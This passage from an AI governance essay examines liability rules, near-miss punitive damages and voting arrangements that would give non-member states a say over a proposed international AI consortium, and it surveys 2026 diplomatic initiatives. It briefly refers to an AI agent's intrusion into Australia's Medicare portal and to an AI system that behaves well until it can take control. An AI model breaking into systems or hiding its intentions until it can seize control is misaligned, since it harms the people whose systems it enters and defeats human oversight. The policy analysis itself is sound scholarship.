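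Trout expects insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research. American nuclear operators also monitor one another through an industry body that once helped force out a utility's chief executive. A consortium with a monopoly would have no similar developers to monitor it or share its losses, and few insurers could cover a catastrophe without government support. If its members insured it, they might have the same reasons as the consortium to underestimate the risk.

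Trout argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than take more care. If a power company did less, people might lose useful electricity. But a consortium at a danger threshold might respond by stopping, which might be what the world as a whole would want.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay more than the damage they cause in small accidents. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that the worst AI disasters would make compensation impossible. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If p is the probability of the disaster, L its cost and q the probability of a near miss, the extra award needed is:

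D = pL/q

Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage that no court could make the developer pay for, and a 1% chance of causing a near miss. The expected loss from the uncollectable damage is $1 billion. A $100 billion award after a near miss would raise the developer's expected payment by the same $1 billion. If near misses were ten times rarer, the award would have to be $1 trillion.

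Weil acknowledges in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that his proposal can deter a large disaster only if smaller, more likely accidents would come first. The proposal would therefore do little about an AI system that behaved well until it could take control. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was, which would have been difficult after the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. Large penalties could also give developers a reason to conceal near misses.

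Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until governments introduce regulation. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should have the leading role. The case for regulation is stronger for a consortium, because its members could limit their own liability by treaty, though they might also control the regulator.

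### Nobody left to collect

Liability cannot deter an extinction-level catastrophe in the usual way, because no one would be left to award damages or receive them. Members that ignored outsiders would therefore accept the same risk of extinction with unlimited liability as with none.

People born after a smaller catastrophe would also have trouble claiming compensation. The revised Paris Convention allows 30 years for claims over injury or death, so someone who fell ill more than 30 years after a nuclear accident could not claim under it. The convention does cover the cost of restoring a damaged environment, which could benefit later generations without requiring them to sue. But no payment could compensate people who are never born because of an extinction.

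The members could instead pay outsiders before taking the risk. At $10 million per life, they would owe about $74 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone outside MacAskill's nine founding states. For a 1% chance, they would owe about $740 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output. The members could not pay that, so a rule requiring payment in advance would stop the project unless the outsiders accepted less.

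## Could non-members be given a say over when to stop?

Outsiders who could refuse an advance payment would in effect decide whether the project went ahead. A treaty could also give them a direct say, ranging from early warning of a dangerous step to the power to forbid it.

### Should everyone at risk have a vote?

Democratic theorists often hold that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. The philosopher Robert Goodin examined this all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that a group can't vote on who its members are, because it would first have to decide who may vote. Territory and nationality usually determine membership instead, but Goodin thinks they make sense only as rough signs that people's interests depend on one another. A dangerous AI system would make people's interests depend on one another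 across every border.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is circular if taken literally. All outsiders run a risk from a system only if the consortium votes to deploy it rather than abandon it, so nobody could know who was entitled to vote until after the vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, and accepts that this could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

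Robert Nozick had already described a difficult case for such principles in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it, because she has a right to decide whom she marries. A consortium would have trouble using this defence, since no state has a similar right to risk the lives of another state's citizens. David Miller's more practical objection, in *Democracy's Domain* (2009), is that voters need enough trust and mutual understanding to deliberate together, and a worldwide electorate may have neither. This objection is stronger against a world parliament than against a vote only on whether to stop.

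Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. In our main example, outsiders would gain 0.2 from success and lose 7.2 in a catastrophe, so they have 7.4 at stake, compared with 2.6 for the members. Outsiders would therefore get 74% of the votes.

### From notice to veto

From weakest to strongest, outsiders could have notice, consultation, an observer's seat, a vote, the power to trigger a pause, or a veto.

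After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed to warn one another promptly about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Under a similar agreement, Australia would have learned about the OpenAI agent sooner, but only after the agent had broken in. Notice before a deployment would be more useful, because outsiders could at least repair their software and prepare their hospitals.

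Consultation also lets non-members object. Under a 1991 convention signed at Espoo in Finland, a government planning a project that may do serious harm across a border must inform the countries at risk and take their comments into account, but it can then go ahead anyway. Even breaking such a duty may have few consequences. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken a treaty by failing to notify and negotiate with Argentina before authorising pulp mills on their shared river. The court found no breach of Uruguay's duties on pollution, and the mill already in operation stayed open.

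Observers can follow the discussion but can't vote. In January 2027, members of a new treaty on the high seas will meet to set rules on money and data. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* warns that 32 African states will only be observers unless they join in time. The 22 African states that have joined make up 21% of the members. By our arithmetic, it would take six more African members to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority, and 20 to block those that need two-thirds.

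Outsiders might instead have the power to delay a deployment but not forbid it. The European Union gives national parliaments a mild version of this power. If enough of them object to a proposed law, the European Commission must review the proposal but can then keep it. Parliaments forced three such reviews between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals.

In our example, outsiders with the power to call a pause would use it too often, because they would lose little from a delay. But each unnecessary pause would only postpone the benefits, and the treaty could limit the length and number of pauses.

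A veto is much stronger. Outsiders would use it to stop any system with a risk above 2.7%, although the world as a whole would accept up to 10%. The members could correct this by paying outsiders for their consent. At a risk of 7%, the members expect to gain 0.62 and the outsiders to lose 0.32, so a payment of 0.4 would leave both better off. At 15%, the members expect to gain 0.41 and the outsiders to lose 0.91, so the members would not be willing to pay enough to cover the loss. In principle, a veto that outsiders can sell would therefore stop the consortium at the 10% limit. This could work even when the risk is extinction, because outsiders would be paid before the risk is taken.

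### Who could block a vote in MacAskill's consortium?

MacAskill divides the votes in proportion to equity: 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders, up to 23% for later investors and 10% for countries in good standing. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The plan deliberately limits other countries' influence to a few decisions, which Forethought says makes it more feasible and less bureaucratic.

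Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The founders together have 67%, just enough to pass them even if everyone else votes against.

| States voting in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| All founders except one of average size | 65.1% | Passes | Fails |
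| United States and all later investors | 75% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The table assumes that every share carries a vote, which is doubtful for the reserved 10%. The draft treaty that Forethought published ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and most of the countries with reserved equity would not be members. Companies that bought equity would have no votes, which would also raise the founders' share of the votes above what the table shows.

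The draft lists deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its goals as major decisions, but not training a model. The members would need a two-thirds majority to adopt a scaling policy, which sets the rules for when development may continue. A strict policy could restrain the United States, but the draft has no rule for what happens if the members can't agree on one. Someone would also have to judge whether a new model had reached one of the policy's thresholds, and if that were an ordinary decision, the United States could make it alone. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block any attempt to enforce the policy against it.

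In the body of his paper, MacAskill also requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this test. The test would let any four founders stop the United States and the later investors from deploying a model. Without it, the United States and those investors could deploy one over the objections of all eight other founders, as the 75% in the table shows. The leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, but non-members would have neither protection.

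A treaty could give non-members a say by requiring a separate majority among countries in good standing before any deployment. But the founders could bypass this requirement, because their 67% lets them decide which countries are in good standing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would concentrate power even more, but it starts with a ban on developing superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the ban and be the first members of the council that governs it. Other powerful states could join later, but the plan limits how many parties must agree to change the terms, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The two countries have about 21% of the world's people, and everyone else would depend on them to keep the ban, although a deadlock between them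 would leave it in place.

### When one eager party can act for everyone

Climate engineering raises a similar problem. Reflecting sunlight back into space might cool the planet so cheaply that one country could do it alone. The country that wanted the most cooling could impose its choice on everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem and designed a voting rule for it in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015).

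In a simple version of his model, each country has an ideal amount of cooling. Every unit too little costs it a, and every unit too much costs it b. If a share v of countries want one more unit, the world gains from adding it when:

va > (1 − v)b, which is the same as v > b/(a + b).

Countries should vote on each further unit of cooling, and the majority required should be b/(a + b), where a is the harm from too little cooling and b is the harm from too much. If the two are equally bad, a simple majority is enough. If too much is twice as bad, the required majority is two-thirds, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%.

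By this reasoning, MacAskill's two-thirds rule suits a technology for which going too far is twice as bad as stopping too soon. In our main example, the harm from a catastrophe is nine times the benefit of success, which implies a 90% majority. The reserved 10% would then be almost enough to block a deployment. Weitzman's rule also assumes that the eager country accepts the result and can't outvote the rest. But a country with 52% of the votes could outvote the rest whenever a simple majority was enough.

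In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013), Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira modelled regions forming coalitions to decide how much to cool the planet. They used climate model results to estimate how each region would fare. Once a coalition was powerful enough to act, its members gained by keeping out regions that wanted a different amount of cooling, so they preferred the smallest coalition that could still control the temperature.

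An AI consortium would face the same temptation. In our earlier example, admitting a state that would get few of the benefits and bear many of the losses roughly halved the risk the members would accept, so members eager to deploy would want to keep such a state out. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, they could do so even if the state was willing to pay and obey the rules, because excluding such an applicant is a major decision, and the founders' votes are enough for those.

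### How existing bodies share power

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. A state outside the Council may join a discussion that specially affects its interests, but it can't vote. Because the Council must pass a resolution to restrain anyone, a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself. In an AI consortium, a veto would halt the project only if the consortium needed a vote to continue. If it needed a vote to stop, a veto would keep the project running.

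The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters, gives non-investors more power. Its 36-member council has separate chambers for large consumers of minerals, investors, exporters and developing countries. An important decision normally fails if most members of any chamber oppose it, so developing countries can block it even if they have invested nothing.

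Mining plans are an exception. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. The investors' chamber has four members, so two of them can save a plan that everyone else opposes. The United States has never joined the Authority, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up US permits for mining in international waters.

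The original Intelsat gave smaller members more power over time. Under its interim agreement of 1964, the American company Comsat had 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. MacAskill's two-thirds rule is similar, since the United States would need another 14.7 points. Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40% and created an assembly where each state had one vote. By then the satellites were already in service. A consortium that followed the same timetable might share power only after it had made the most dangerous decisions.

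### Objections to giving outsiders power

Outsiders with a veto could hold up a good project to get more money. At the 7% risk considered above, a total payment of 0.32 would cover the outsiders' expected losses. But if ten outside states each had a veto and demanded 0.07, the total of 0.70 would exceed the 0.62 that the members expected to gain, and the deal would fail. Giving outsiders a single veto, exercised by majority vote, would reduce this problem.

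Leaks are a second danger. Outsiders can't judge a deployment without knowing what the system can do and how it fails, and this information could help someone steal or misuse the system. MacAskill lists weaker security as a possible drawback of adding more countries to a project. To reduce this risk, outsiders might appoint a few evaluators to examine the system in a secure facility and report only whether it met the agreed standard. Their governments would then have to trust the evaluators' judgment without seeing the evidence.

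The members could also buy votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average when the country gained a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The smallest states' votes would probably be the cheapest.

Outsiders might vote for speed even without a bribe. Poverty is one reason, since poorer people would accept more risk for the sake of growth in Jones's model. Low life expectancy, about 55 years in Nigeria compared with 85 in Japan, may also seem to give people more to gain from early medical advances, but it is a weaker reason for haste because poor countries tend to have young populations. About 1.3% of Japan's population dies each year, compared with 0.7% of India's, so a year's delay in finding a cure for ageing might kill a larger share of Japanese people than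 of Indians.

A generous share of the benefits would push outsiders in the same direction. A consortium in a hurry could therefore win their support by promising them such a share, whether or not it intended to keep the promise.

### Who could speak for people not yet born?

Goodin's principle gives no obvious reason to leave out people who will be born later. If votes were proportional to stakes, a trustee for future generations would get 89% of the votes in our example with L = 90, because 81 of the 91 units at stake belong to people not yet born. The trustee would be nearly a dictator, and the people it represented could never dismiss it. Trustees might also disagree about what future people would want, since future people could also benefit if a safe system arrived sooner.

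A power to delay would be less dangerous if misused. In 2009 the political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed that one-third of a legislature should be able to postpone a law until after the next election, or demand a referendum, if they believed it could seriously harm posterity. Elected politicians would use this power themselves, rather than a commissioner appointed for future generations. In MacAskill's consortium, the non-founders' 33% would fall just short of the one-third Ekeli's proposal requires.

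A group may also decide differently when one member has the job of representing future generations. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) asked groups of three students to divide money in a game where taking more left less for the next group. When one member had to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member. The students gave up only small sums, whereas a consortium that stopped might give up a cure or a military advantage.

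### What outsiders asked for in 2026

In 2026, governments outside the two leading AI powers asked mainly for information and access. The 22 leaders who first signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September, asked for shared reports of serious safety incidents and for expertise in every region. They also proposed an institution that would convene governments at capability thresholds, set standards and enable verification. It would give outsiders notice and a place to object, but no vote on whether development continued. The signatories included the leaders of Kenya, South Africa and four of MacAskill's proposed founders (Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands).

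InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hoped to bring in the United States and China. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear material but can't order a country to close a reactor. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

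Nine more countries soon signed. Several leaders met online in late October to discuss next steps, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI failures and near misses (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*).

A declaration in Paris on 9 November went a little further by including some developers. Six governments signed it, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments did not sign. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that went wrong. BetaKit counts ten companies, while Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven and notes that the French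 presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

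WAICO's stated aims are cooperation, fairness and help for developing countries, not control over when anyone trains or deploys a model. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran called for affordable access to AI models and computing power at WAICO's first summit. This gives some support to the worry that outsiders would vote for faster AI development. But governments also tend to ask for what they might get, and a state with no frontier developers of its own had little chance of winning a veto over other countries' developers.

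As far as public reporting shows, no agreement in force in early December gave outsiders a vote on frontier training or the power to pause it. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News (*China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*).
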